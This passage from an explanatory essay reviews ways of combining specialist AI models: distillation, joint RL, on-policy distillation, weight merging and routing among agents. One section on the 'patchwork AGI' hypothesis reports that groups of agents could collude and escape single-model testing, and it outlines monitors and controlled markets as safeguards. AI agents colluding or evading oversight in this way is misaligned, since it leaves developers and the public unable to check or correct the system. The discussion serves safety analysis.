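Joint training fell only 1.6 points short of the specialists on average, and it beat the specialist in GIMP, an image editor. Sun and colleagues also tested two older RL methods, and joint training fell short by 0.8 and 2.2 points with those.

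The final generalist scored 3.9 points higher than the jointly trained model, but it had an extra round of RL after the specialists were trained. Sun and colleagues don't show that the joint run received the same total amount of training, so some of the lead may come from the extra training. They also list a model at 27.9% that appears to be the student before its last round of RL. If so, the student scored 4.3 points below the specialists after copying them, and the final RL added 6.6 points.

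Several of the same researchers got a different result from copying alone in *CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They split the agent into a planner, which decides what to do next, and an executor, which turns the plan into clicks and keystrokes. They left the executor unchanged and trained a specialist planner for each of four scientific programs. The specialists completed 14.4% of tasks on average over eight attempts. A new planner that learned from 770 of their recordings completed 21.0%, with no further RL.

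One possible reason is that a judging system had filtered the recordings for correct actions, so the student learned mostly from its teachers' better attempts. The student also saw all four programs, while each teacher had practised with only one, and CODA credits it with broader knowledge of the software. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. CODA reports that joint RL did worse here too, but gives no figure.

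Distilled networks also outperformed jointly trained ones in the robot studies. The distilled generalist in *UniDex-ViTac* scored about 12 points higher than the joint network, although the two scores came from different kinds of evaluation. On new movements with familiar objects, Adalibieke and colleagues' distilled network succeeded 62.2% of the time, compared with 43.0% for a network that learned all the reference movements together by RL.

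### Why training specialists first can help

RL can only strengthen behaviour that the agent sometimes produces, and useful behaviour is easier to find when there is less to explore. Adalibieke and colleagues say that each specialist trained faster because it had only a narrow set of similar movements to learn. Developers can also give each specialist its own reward and its own rules for ending an attempt. Ending an attempt when the robot fell made sense for learning to kick, but would have made learning to get up impossible.

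A specialist can also use information that would be unavailable in a real home. In *UniDex-ViTac*, the specialists were given each object's exact position, weight and friction. The student learned from their movements but had only a camera and simple touch sensors. Training in stages let the developers find good movements before dealing with limited sensors.

Distillation may also reduce interference. When one network learns several games by RL and gets worse at one of them, it collects worse examples of that game to learn from, which can set it back further. A finished teacher keeps providing good targets however badly the student is doing. Rusu and colleagues suspected that their joint DQN networks were held back by interference, differences in how the games award points, and the instability of learning Q-values. Training on probabilities avoids the problem of different point scales, since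 probabilities always add up to 1 however many points a game awards.

Finished policies also seem to fit in smaller networks than are needed to learn them. In single-game tests, students with one-fifteenth as many weights as their DQN teachers matched them on average. Rusu and colleagues note that small networks trained directly by DQN had done much worse. A network too small to learn several games by trial and error may therefore be able to store the finished policies for all of them.

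None of these experiments measures how much each cause contributes. The starting model may also matter a great deal. Joint training mostly failed on ten Atari games, where the networks started from random weights, but nearly matched the specialists in SEAgent, where training started from UI-TARS. Korniak and colleagues, whose robot policies started from π0.5, found joint RL on 16 picking tasks more efficient than 16 separate runs, though the comparison is loose because the tasks were very similar. If broad pretraining makes exploration easier and interference milder, developers will have less to gain from training specialists afterwards.

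The Atari, football and *UniDex-ViTac* specialists started without broad pretraining, so in those projects the specialists came first. The generalists they produced could play a set of games, play football and lift objects, respectively. SEAgent and CODA cover a wider range of work, but their specialists were developed from one generalist and then used to produce another.

### What the student loses

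The specialists in *UniDex-ViTac* outperformed the student by 26 points on average, but the gap varied widely between objects. It was 3.6 points for a bottle of bleach and 46.8 for a mug. The student's more limited sensors must explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The researchers trained another student on the same recordings and gave it the object's identity and exact position. It succeeded on only 53.4% of attempts, or 58.4% with touch information added, while the specialists succeeded on 94.3%. The specialists still had human movements to follow and more detailed information about forces, but copying recordings seems to have made the students much less precise.

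Limited capacity can also hurt a student's performance. The ten-game student of Rusu and colleagues scored only 31.8% of its teacher's result at Space Invaders. Among students trained on that game alone, one with a quarter of the teacher's weights reached 79% of the teacher's score, but one with about 4% of the weights reached only 21%. Interference from other games can't explain the single-game students' lower scores.

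Scores on the same game can also differ widely between projects. On Seaquest, the ten-game student scored 155% of its teacher's result, while the eight-game student trained by Parisotto and colleagues scored 28%. Their student was no bigger than a single teacher, and they suggest that its Seaquest teacher played too poorly to be a good guide. They describe the student as close to expert level on the other seven games, though it reached only 59% of the teacher's average score on Crazy Climber and 68% on Space Invaders.

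Further RL can recover much of the performance lost in copying. Adalibieke and colleagues used RL to train a second network that corrected the distilled one as it ran. The second network could adjust the reference movement, the description of the object and the final command to the joints. Success on new movements rose from 62.2% to 89.0%. A real robot stayed within the permitted error for an average of 52% of each movement, up from 27%.

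### Tasks that no teacher knew

A student network can match every teacher and still fail at new tasks, so researchers have to test those separately. Parisotto and colleagues distilled teachers for 13 Atari games into a larger network, then used its weights as the starting point for learning seven other games with DQN. The pretrained network learned three of them much faster than a network that started with random weights. After 4 million frames of Breakout, for example, it scored 271 points, compared with 102 for the other network. Parisotto and colleagues think practice at Pong helped, since both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle.

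Learning was only slightly faster on two more games and no faster on Gopher. It was slower on Robotank, a first-person tank game unlike any in the original set. After 10 million frames of Robotank, the distilled network scored 23 points and the network with random weights scored 34. The benefit depended on the new game resembling an old one, and the distilled network still needed millions of frames of practice on the new game.

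Gato's results were also mixed on its four held-out tasks, which Reed and colleagues tested with a smaller version of the network. Broad pretraining worked best for swinging up a pole on a cart and for assembling parts with a simulated robot arm. For collecting apples in a three-dimensional maze, pretraining on other mazes worked as well as pretraining on everything. No form of pretraining helped with boxing, possibly because the game looks so different from the rest of the data. On a real robot, Gato stacked unfamiliar combinations of block shapes about half the time. A policy trained only for stacking did about as well, so Gato's training on hundreds of other tasks made no noticeable difference.

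The recent robot student controllers handled new objects without any tuning. The one in *UniDex-ViTac* lifted unfamiliar objects in 31 of 50 attempts on a real robot, compared with 42 of 60 for familiar ones. This generalisation is useful, but the skill was the same throughout. The main comparisons in SEAgent and CODA tested each generalist only on programs that its specialists had practised with, so they don't show how well it would handle a new one.

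Adalibieke and colleagues tested the distilled network on five objects they had kept out of training. It succeeded 24.1% of the time and joint RL 25.7%, so its 19-point lead over joint RL on new movements did not carry over to new objects. Five objects are too few to show which approach is better. Adding the correcting network raised success to 46.1%, and the system did worse when the researchers trained it on fewer movements.

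## Combining specialist language models into one

Developers of language models also train specialists and combine them, but they usually start by training one broad model and copying it. They train each copy with reinforcement learning on one kind of task, such as mathematics or fixing software, and then produce a single model that should have all the specialists' skills. Several companies described versions of this method in technical reports in 2025 and 2026.

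Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built from twelve specialists. Upstage, a Korean company, first pretrained a model with 250 billion weights on about 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It then tuned the model on example answers and used RL on a broad set of mostly scientific and mathematical tasks. Upstage calls the result a generalist base. It trained the specialists only after this stage. Three were for reasoning (mathematics, science and code). Five were for work with tools, such as searching the web or handling files in an office workspace. The other four were for behaviour towards users, such as following instructions and declining to answer when the model doesn't know. The final stage combined all twelve into one model.

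Companies have practical reasons to train specialists separately. A program can check the answer to a contest problem instantly, while practice at fixing software takes long sessions on a simulated computer. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOPD* that separate teams can choose their own rewards and settings and work at the same time. If one team has to restart its training, the others carry on, whereas restarting a joint run affects every domain.

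The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2025 model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to imitate answers written by specialist models, according to Ma and colleagues. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later model, DeepSeek-V4, used on-policy distillation instead.

Products that join separate agents are weaker evidence that specialist models can be combined. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined the abilities of Operator, an agent that clicked and typed on websites, and deep research, an agent that read many sources and wrote reports. But a company can build such a product by giving one model both sets of tools and training it on both kinds of task, without merging the networks behind the earlier products.

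### How multi-teacher on-policy distillation works

Ma and colleagues, most of them at the electronics company Xiaomi, call their method multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). It has three stages:

1. Developers tune a pretrained model on example answers from every domain they care about.
2. They make one copy per domain and train it by RL, which produces the specialists. The specialists' weights don't change after this.
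3. Another copy of the stage 1 model becomes the student and learns from all the specialists.

In each step of the third stage, the student generates answers to a batch of prompts. Every prompt has a domain label, and the software sends each answer to the specialist for that domain. For every token in the answer, the specialist computes how likely it would have been to generate that token after the text before it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. Scoring an answer this way is much faster than generating one, and the specialists can score finished answers while the student is still generating others, so they added almost no time in Xiaomi's system.

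The training loss is a KL divergence, but in the opposite direction to the one in the towel example. At each position it is

reverse KL = Σ S(v) × ln[S(v) ÷ T(v)],

where S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the specialist give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training averages this over all the positions in the answer. Because the student's own probabilities now weight the sum, the loss mostly penalises the student for doing things that the specialist wouldn't do. It is more lenient when the student neglects one of the specialist's rarer choices. For the student in the towel example that overshot to 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is only 0.071 in this direction, compared with 0.144 in the other.

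Computing the sum for every token in the vocabulary is expensive, so Ma and colleagues mainly use a shortcut that looks only at the token y that the student actually wrote. Its advantage is

A = ln T(y) − ln S(y).

A positive advantage makes the student more likely to write that token in the same situation, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the student gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The first token has an advantage of ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 0.41 and the second has ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4) = −1.39. The average over the student's choices is 0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 1.39 = −0.31, the negative of the reverse KL. Strengthening tokens with high advantages therefore reduces the divergence on average. Ma and colleagues limit the advantage to between −5 and 5 so that one very unlikely token can't dominate a training step.

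Ordinary RL usually gives one reward for a whole answer. MOPD gives feedback on every token, so a 5,000-token answer provides 5,000 pieces of feedback. This is why MOPD can learn from far fewer answers.

Researchers disagree about how much of the specialist's distribution is needed to train the student. Ma and colleagues also compared the two models on the specialist's 64 most likely tokens at each position, and got slightly worse results than with the shortcut. Chang and colleagues, who combined models that work with images and text, saw gains of 1.7 to 2.0 points when they compared many or all tokens, but only 0.5 points with the shortcut. Upstage compares all 196,608 tokens in its vocabulary. Its twelve specialists are too large to fit on the training chips together, so the system loads them one at a time from ordinary memory.

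### Six ways to combine three specialists

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with five other methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained specialists for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering from the same tuned checkpoint. Every method started from that checkpoint or from those specialists.

The domains leave different amounts of room for improvement, so the comparison uses a normalised score:

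(method − starting model) ÷ (specialist − starting model).

A method scores 0 if it does no better than the starting model and 1 if it matches the specialist. In software engineering, the starting model fixed 35.8% of the test problems, the specialist 51.2% and the MOPD student 50.4%. The student's score is (50.4 − 35.8) ÷ (51.2 − 35.8) = 14.6 ÷ 15.4 = 0.95. The table gives each domain's score, calculated from the published results, and the average that Ma and colleagues report.

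| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Joint RL on all three domains | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Task arithmetic on the specialists' weights | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Imitation of the specialists' answers | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| RL on one domain after another | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
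| Plain averaging of the specialists' weights | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

Imitation was weakest in software engineering, where an attempt could involve up to 50 rounds of editing and testing. This fits the problem of the dropped towel. Sequential RL trained the model on instruction following, mathematics and software engineering, in that order, and the model got worse at mathematics during the software engineering stage.

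Joint RL came closest to MOPD, trailing it only slightly. In software engineering, it solved eight fewer of the benchmark's 500 problems, and each model attempted each problem only once. On one of the two mathematics contests, joint RL scored higher, at 52.7% against 51.5%.

MOPD's efficiency also depends on whether the specialists' training is counted. The student reached about the specialists' level after roughly 25,000 practice answers in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while joint RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But the specialists had already used about 175,000, 175,000 and 150,000 answers, about as many as the whole joint run, so MOPD used somewhat more in total.

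Xiaomi used the same method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights. The student scored higher than the relevant specialist on five of seven benchmarks, and its largest shortfall was 2.2 points. That comparison doesn't include joint RL, so it shows that MOPD works at a large scale but not that it is the best choice there.

### Merging weights

Weight merging skips the final stage of training. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed that averaging the weights of several models tuned from the same starting point could improve accuracy, and they called the results model soups. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues developed a more flexible method called task arithmetic. They subtract the base model's weights from a specialist's, which leaves a list of changes called a task vector. They can then add several task vectors to the base:

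merged weights = base + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + …,

where Δ₁ is the first specialist's task vector and α₁ is a number that sets how much of it to use.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.56, 0.50 and 0.47 in three specialists. Plain averaging gives 0.51. The specialists' changes from the base model are 0.06, 0 and −0.03, so task arithmetic with every α equal to 1 gives 0.53. Averaging three specialists is the same as task arithmetic with every α equal to one third, which shrinks each specialist's changes to a third. That may be why plain averaging recovered only about a third of the specialists' gains in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

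Shrinking the changes isn't always so harmful. Chang and colleagues merged five specialists for images and text, using an α of 0.2 for each. Their method also dropped a random part of each task vector and enlarged the rest to compensate. The base model averaged 58.1 points over five domains, and the merged model reached 67.6 with no further training. A model that matched the best specialist in every domain would have scored 70.9. Two of the five specialists had already been trained on many domains before their own RL, so the task vectors probably overlapped and reinforced one another.

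Task arithmetic can also cause interference because it applies every specialist's changes to every input. A change that helps with algebra also affects how the model writes code. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) reduce this interference by accounting for which inputs each change matters to. They record the inputs that reach every layer of the network as each specialist answers a few hundred problems from its own domain. They then solve an equation for the weights that best reproduce each specialist's output on its own inputs.

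For a single weight, the solution is an average of the specialists' changes, in which each change counts in proportion to the specialist's average squared input to that weight. Suppose the mathematics specialist raised a weight by 0.06, the coding specialist lowered it by 0.02, and the average squared input to that weight is 9 in mathematics and 1 in coding. The best compromise is (0.06 × 9 − 0.02 × 1) ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.052, close to the mathematics specialist's change of 0.06. Coding performance suffers little because the coding specialist hardly uses that weight.

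Yang, Fan and colleagues tested this on two specialists made from Olmo 3 7B, an open model. The merged model averaged 61.1% over seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist, 53.6% for the coding specialist and 31.6% for the base. This average favours the merged model because each specialist is also tested on the other's domain. On each domain's own tests, the merged model usually scored slightly lower than the specialist, for example 84.1% against 86.0% on one set of coding problems. The choice of recordings mattered a lot. On a hard contest, the method did no better than task arithmetic until the researchers removed recordings in which the mathematics specialist got stuck repeating itself up to the length limit.

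### Why a common origin matters

Merging depends on each weight having a similar role in every model, which is unlikely if the models were trained separately. For example, two tiny networks could both calculate x − y in different ways. In the first, unit 1 reads x, unit 2 reads y, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In the second, unit 1 reads y, unit 2 reads x, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. Averaging their weights makes both units read half of x plus half of y, and makes both output weights (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0, so the merged network always outputs zero.

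Large networks have an enormous number of such equivalent arrangements, and two that start from different random weights will almost certainly end up in different ones. Researchers can sometimes line up the units before averaging. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues did this in 2022 with small, independently trained image classifiers and lost almost no accuracy. But their main tests merged networks that had learned the same task, which is easier than merging networks with different skills.

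Specialists copied from one model begin with the same arrangement, and RL seems to leave it mostly intact. Yang, Fan and colleagues found that RL typically moved the weights by only about one step in the 16-bit number format that stores them. Still, specialists with a common origin may not merge well if they train long enough to drift apart. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a study of specialists that have diverged substantially, describes the gains from merging large language models as less reliable and uses merging only to give distillation a better start.

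Distillation doesn't combine weights, but a stronger teacher can still produce a worse student. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics but had not been trained from the student's checkpoint. They kept the other two specialists. With the shortcut loss, the student's average normalised score fell from 0.937 to 0.600. With the loss that compares 64 tokens, training collapsed after about 18 steps, and the student then solved fewer than 1% of the contest problems.

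The damage was almost entirely in mathematics. With the shortcut loss, the student scored about −0.15 in mathematics, slightly worse than before training with any teacher, but 0.99 in instruction following and 0.96 in software engineering. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the student and its teacher, a divergence of about 0.19 per token at the start, compared with 0.04 for the original specialist. The larger model would rarely have written what the student wrote, so most of its feedback was negative. This discouraged the student's usual reasoning without showing it a complete alternative.

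The outside teacher was itself a Qwen3 model from Alibaba, so being in the same product family didn't help. But it differed from the original specialist in size and strength as well as origin, and the researchers tried only one such teacher in one domain. The result is good evidence that a stronger model can be a worse teacher when its habits differ from the student's, but weaker evidence that a common origin matters in itself, since it may only be a convenient way to keep teacher and student similar.

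The Atari experiments support this narrower reading. In both Rusu et al. and Parisotto et al., students learned from teachers that had each started from different random weights, even when the student generated the situations. But an Atari player chooses among at most 18 actions, while a language model chooses among more than a hundred thousand tokens, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. A language model therefore has many more ways to reach situations its teacher would never reach.

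Language models can also learn from unrelated teachers by imitation. Ma and colleagues' starting model had learned to follow instructions partly from answers written by gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. Chang and colleagues mention developers who trained their specialists in separate pipelines and briefly tuned the student on example answers before on-policy distillation. This tuning could bring the student close enough to the specialists for their feedback to be useful. A common origin therefore looks close to essential for merging weights, helpful for on-policy distillation and unnecessary for imitation.

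### Results less favourable to distillation

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported much poorer results for MOPD in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*. They trained mathematics, coding and instruction-following specialists from Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. At every size, a student taught by all three specialists did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. The table gives average percentages over six benchmarks.

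| Method | 9 billion weights | 4 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.1 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| MOPD | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| Distillation from the best single specialist | 58.5 | 50.9 | 28.8 |
| MOPD with rescaled feedback | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.5 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
| Imitation of the specialists' answers | 62.6 | 55.9 | 32.9 |

On Ma and colleagues' scale, MOPD's result for the largest model works out to about 0.26, compared with their 0.937. Its average mathematics score was slightly below the starting model's.

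Li and colleagues trace the problem to the size of the feedback. The instruction-following specialist's advantages varied 2.3 to 4.4 times as much as those from all three specialists combined, while the mathematics specialist's varied about half as much. Although the three domains had equal weight in the loss, instruction following supplied 94% of the overall gradient in one model at the start of training, so the student was in effect learning mostly from one teacher.

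Their remedy, Domain-Normalized MOPD, multiplies each specialist's advantages by the ratio of the overall spread to that specialist's own spread, keeping the ratio between 0.25 and 4. If the overall spread is 1 and the mathematics specialist's is 0.5, its feedback counts double. This improved the average at every size, and most of the benefit came from giving less weight to the instruction-following feedback. It restored much of the gain in mathematics, but task arithmetic and imitation still did better.

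Several differences might explain why the two teams' results are so far apart. Ma and colleagues' mathematics specialist had gained about 9 points over the starting model, while the largest one in Li and colleagues' study had gained about 4, so Li and colleagues' student had less to learn. Their main runs also lasted only 80 updates, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, while the imitation student learned from answers twice as long. At the largest size, the rescaled version's lead over the best single-teacher student grew from about 1 point to 2.6 when both trained for another 80 updates. The methods did not use equal amounts of computation, so the table can't establish that imitation is better in general.

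*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) also found strong alternatives to MOPD. Weight merging recovered 99.0% of the specialists' gains on Qwen3-8B and 87.3% on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. It worked better when the specialists' domains overlapped less. Joint RL recovered most of the gains in all eight combinations of model and task set, and with two of the four models it came close to the specialists or beat them.

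Merging and distillation can also work together. Chang and colleagues gave their merged model 50 updates of MOPD, which raised its average score from 67.6 to 69.8. When they started from the base model instead, 200 updates brought the average only to 67.7, about where the merged model had started. Searching for better merging coefficients made little difference to the score after distillation. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit on a model with 3 billion weights. Merging alone scored 31.5 and plain MOPD 31.4, while merging followed by a modified form of MOPD scored 32.2.

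No method comes out best in every study. The ranking seems to depend on how far the specialists have moved from their common base model, how much they have improved and how long the final training lasts. The studies more consistently support the weaker claim that several methods can put most of the skills of specialists with a common base into one model.

### Whether the combined skills work together

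A model could acquire two specialists' skills and still fail to use them at the same time. It might reason carefully when given a prompt that looks like a mathematics problem and follow a user's wishes when given one that looks like a conversation, but fail to do both when a conversation contains a mathematics problem. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls this "split-braining" and describes a test for it.

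Reflection, an AI company, trained one expert for reasoning and work with tools and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. It then trained a student model on example answers, some of them written by the two experts, but the student still did not fully match their performance. MOPD closed most of the remaining gap. When a task needed both experts, the software chose between them at random. Each expert supervised half of the student's attempts at following instructions and working with long documents.

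The final model scored higher than the better of its listed teachers on 11 of 15 benchmarks. On a test of reasoning over long documents, it scored 78.7, compared with 66.3 and 78.0 for the two teachers. Scores fell on some other benchmarks, including from 43.4 to 40.2 on a software benchmark.

To test for split-braining, Reflection put hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. The student's reasoning did not get significantly worse. But while building the test, the researchers found that the skills had combined only partly. Models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger signs of a conversation before they behaved like the conversational expert. Similarly, in Yuan and colleagues' experiments with composed functions, a model that had learned each function separately still needed practice at using them together.

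Most of the other comparisons, like those in SEAgent and CODA, test the combined model only in domains where it had a specialist to learn from. Upstage aims only to match its specialists, so it does not reward its student for correct answers, though doing so might help the student outdo them.

### Specialists made from a generalist

The recipe supports one premise of the accumulation argument, that developers can build skills separately and then combine them. It gives much less support to the idea that general ability comes from combining them. Before Ma and colleagues trained any specialists, their starting model could solve about half of the contest mathematics problems and fix more than a third of the software faults, so the specialists improved on abilities that broad training had produced.

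Even the improvement didn't require separate specialists. Joint RL, which trains the generalist on every domain at once, reached 0.882 in the same experiment and also did well in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. Interference evidently still lowers performance, but by far less than it did for networks that learned ten Atari games from random weights. For a language model developer, the main advantage of specialists is being able to run and repair each one separately.

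The process can continue after the specialists are combined. Ma and colleagues used their combined model as the starting point for new mathematics and instruction-following specialists, which raised the normalised score to 1.030. A second round of distillation then raised the student's score from 0.937 to 0.986. In this kind of cycle, each generation of specialists comes from a generalist and helps train the next generalist, but the first generation still depends on a model that learned broadly from text.

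## Keeping the specialists separate and routing work among them

Developers can also leave the specialists as they are and pass work between them. This avoids the losses that come with distillation and merging, because each specialist keeps its own weights. A company can replace its folding controller without retraining the dishwashing one, and can use a small, cheap model wherever one is good enough. But something has to decide which specialist does each task.

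The simplest arrangement is a router, which sends each request to one specialist. A more complex one uses a coordinator, which divides a request into parts, assigns them to specialists and combines the results. Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services would need both. In SayCan, a 2022 robot system, a language model helped choose which trained skill to run next.

### One request from start to finish

Tomašev and colleagues describe a four-agent financial report, which is a useful example of where errors enter. A client might ask whether a company's profits are still growing.

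1. The coordinator divides the work. It may misunderstand the request, or forget to tell the others which years the client cares about.
2. A search agent looks for news and company filings. It may return a filing that the company has since corrected.
3. A document agent extracts the revenue and net income. It may read thousands as millions.
4. An analysis agent calculates the trend in code. Its arithmetic can be perfect and its answer still wrong, because it has only the numbers it received.
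5. The coordinator writes the summary. It may leave out a warning, but it can also notice that two findings contradict each other and send one back.

Some errors occur when one agent passes work to another. The document agent might read a footnote explaining that much of the profit came from selling a building, but pass on the profit figure without the footnote. The analysis agent would then treat the sale as growth, even though each agent had done its assigned task.

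### What the arithmetic of long chains leaves out

The earlier 60% success rate for a ten-step chore, with each step 95% reliable, assumes that failures are independent and uncorrected. If the steps tend to fail on the same difficult requests, the success rate is higher, reaching 95% when they all fail on exactly the same ones. But agents that share weaknesses are worse at checking each other's work.

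Adjusting after a failed attempt can work much better than simply trying again. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, tested a real robot making pour-over coffee. At one step with the paper filter, the robot recovered from 8% of failures by trying again. It recovered from 82% when an added network used the record of the failed attempt to adjust the next one. If all ten steps of the task had these recovery rates, the chance of finishing would rise from 62% to 91%.

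A single agent that does all ten steps has the same problem with long chains, because its success rates for each step also multiply. But separate agents add handovers. If each of the nine handovers preserves everything important 99% of the time, the overall chance of success falls from 60% to 55%.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call general ability that first appears in a group of agents "patchwork AGI". Each task would go to whichever agent has the best skills or tools for it. They consider this plausible enough for safety researchers to prepare for, but don't claim that it must happen.

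One economic argument for separate specialists is that the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates a market for many specialised agents and for software that directs work among them. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised one might still cost slightly less.

The technical argument starts from the limits of a single agent, which can consider only so much text and has access to only some tools. The software that developers build around a model to help it in one field can also make it worse in others, so agents with the same underlying model may become specialists. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents find and use one another's tools and skills. Agents can also exchange information much faster than people can, and a coordinator can deal with each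 one directly, without layers of management.

Tomašev and colleagues expect the pace to depend on how cheaply companies can connect agents. General ability might accumulate gradually or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. General ability might not require a coordinator if agents can buy skills from each other. People could also supply missing skills, and the result would still count as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals.

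The hypothesis depends partly on single models continuing to have large gaps in their abilities. Some of those gaps have been closing quickly, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows.

If the hypothesis is right, much current safety work has the wrong target. Developers train one model to behave well, monitor its reasoning and test it before release. A single company might not be able to do this for a patchwork of agents, because the agents could have different owners and might start working together only after release. Even if each agent passes its own tests, the group could still collude or make mistakes that nobody is clearly responsible for. There might also be no definite moment when the group becomes an AGI.

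Tomašev and colleagues still want each agent to be safe, but they would add safeguards for the group. Agents would trade in controlled markets, separated from the open internet and the financial system, and people would have to approve actions with outside effects. Monitors would look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. These controls would probably be hard to maintain, because the commercial pressure that is supposed to create the patchwork also encourages companies to connect their agents to outside systems.

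### A mathematical case for many agents

Liao, Li and colleagues go further in *Position* (2026) and argue that AGI requires systems of agents. Their paper, which appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, relies mainly on mathematics.

One part of the argument concerns what they call the Average Trap. A network trained on several tasks settles on the weights with the lowest average loss, and these may not be the best weights for any one task. The extra loss is roughly

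Σ (αₖ ÷ 2) × (distance from task k's best weights)²,

where αₖ is task k's share of the training. Distance counts for more in directions where that task's loss rises steeply.

Suppose a network has a single weight, w. The loss for folding is w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the loss for dishwashing is 4(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. If both chores count equally, the average loss is lowest at w = 0.8, which leaves a loss of 0.64 for folding and 0.16 for dishwashing. Two specialists, each with its own weight, would both have a loss of zero.

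However, one network with two weights and an input that named the chore would do the same. Large networks often have many sets of weights that work well for a task, and if one set suits every task, the penalty disappears. The formula describes interference but leaves out transfer, which is the main reason to train on several tasks together.

Liao and colleagues also compare how much data each approach needs. With N examples, the error of a network that learns from D-dimensional inputs shrinks like N^(−1/D). If each specialist handles only d dimensions, its error shrinks like N^(−1/d). Halving the error would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much data when D = 20, but only 16 times as much when d = 4.

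This comparison favors the specialists because it assumes that someone has already divided the tasks correctly, while the single network has to learn without using that division. A network might learn the division itself, as the jointly trained experts in Drexler's translation example did. Liao and colleagues treat such networks as a form of routing, so their mathematics gives clearer support for dividing the work than for training the specialists separately.

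Liao and colleagues calculate the expected harm from routing mistakes by multiplying the chance of choosing the wrong specialist by the harm that choice does. When the router is a neural network, their bound on the routing error rate grows with the square root of the number of specialists, so going from 10 specialists to 40 doubles the bound unless the router gets four times as many training examples. They conclude that there is a best number of specialists, because too few are too broad and too many overload the router. But the term for the specialists' own errors in their formula also grows with the number of specialists, so the conclusion follows only if dividing the work more finely makes each part simpler to learn.

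For longer chains, they multiply the factors by which each agent increases or reduces an error in its input. If three agents in a row each double an error, it becomes eight times as large, and a check that then cuts it to a tenth leaves it at 0.8 times its original size. They recommend putting such checks after long chains and before important decisions. They accept that groups of agents often fail in practice, and attribute this to poorly designed connections between the agents.

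### When several agents beat one

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups that had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. It tested four kinds of group, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind, the agents worked independently and software combined their answers. The other three used a coordinator, a debate among equals, or both. For each benchmark, the table shows how the average success rate of the best and worst kinds of group differed from that of a single agent.

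| Tasks | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all benchmarks and groups was −0.3%. Groups did well at financial analysis because agents could study news, company filings and business operations separately before the coordinator combined their findings. Crafting has few parts that agents can do at the same time. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. In a group, one agent researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that everyone could already see. This used up the budget without helping the agent that did the crafting.

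Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents usually stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software and command-line tasks, but on office work the best group outperformed a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. In the strictest statistical check, the effect behind the threshold was suggestive but not statistically significant. If the rule holds, better models will reduce the benefit of using groups of agents on any given task, though people may then assign harder tasks. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from 2025.

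The study also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced, but groups failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

In *ST-Bench*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for groups of agents on 100 data-analysis tasks taken from published Earth science. Nine of ten multi-agent set-ups beat the cheapest single agent, and the best scored nearly three times as high. All of them used GPT-5. The groups scored higher mostly because they produced a usable result more often; their usable results were about as good as the single agent's. The best set-up took about four times as long as the single agent, while another got most of the benefit in less than twice the time. The researchers had also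 optimised the groups' workflows on practice questions, so having more agents may not fully explain the lead.

### Choosing from a large library

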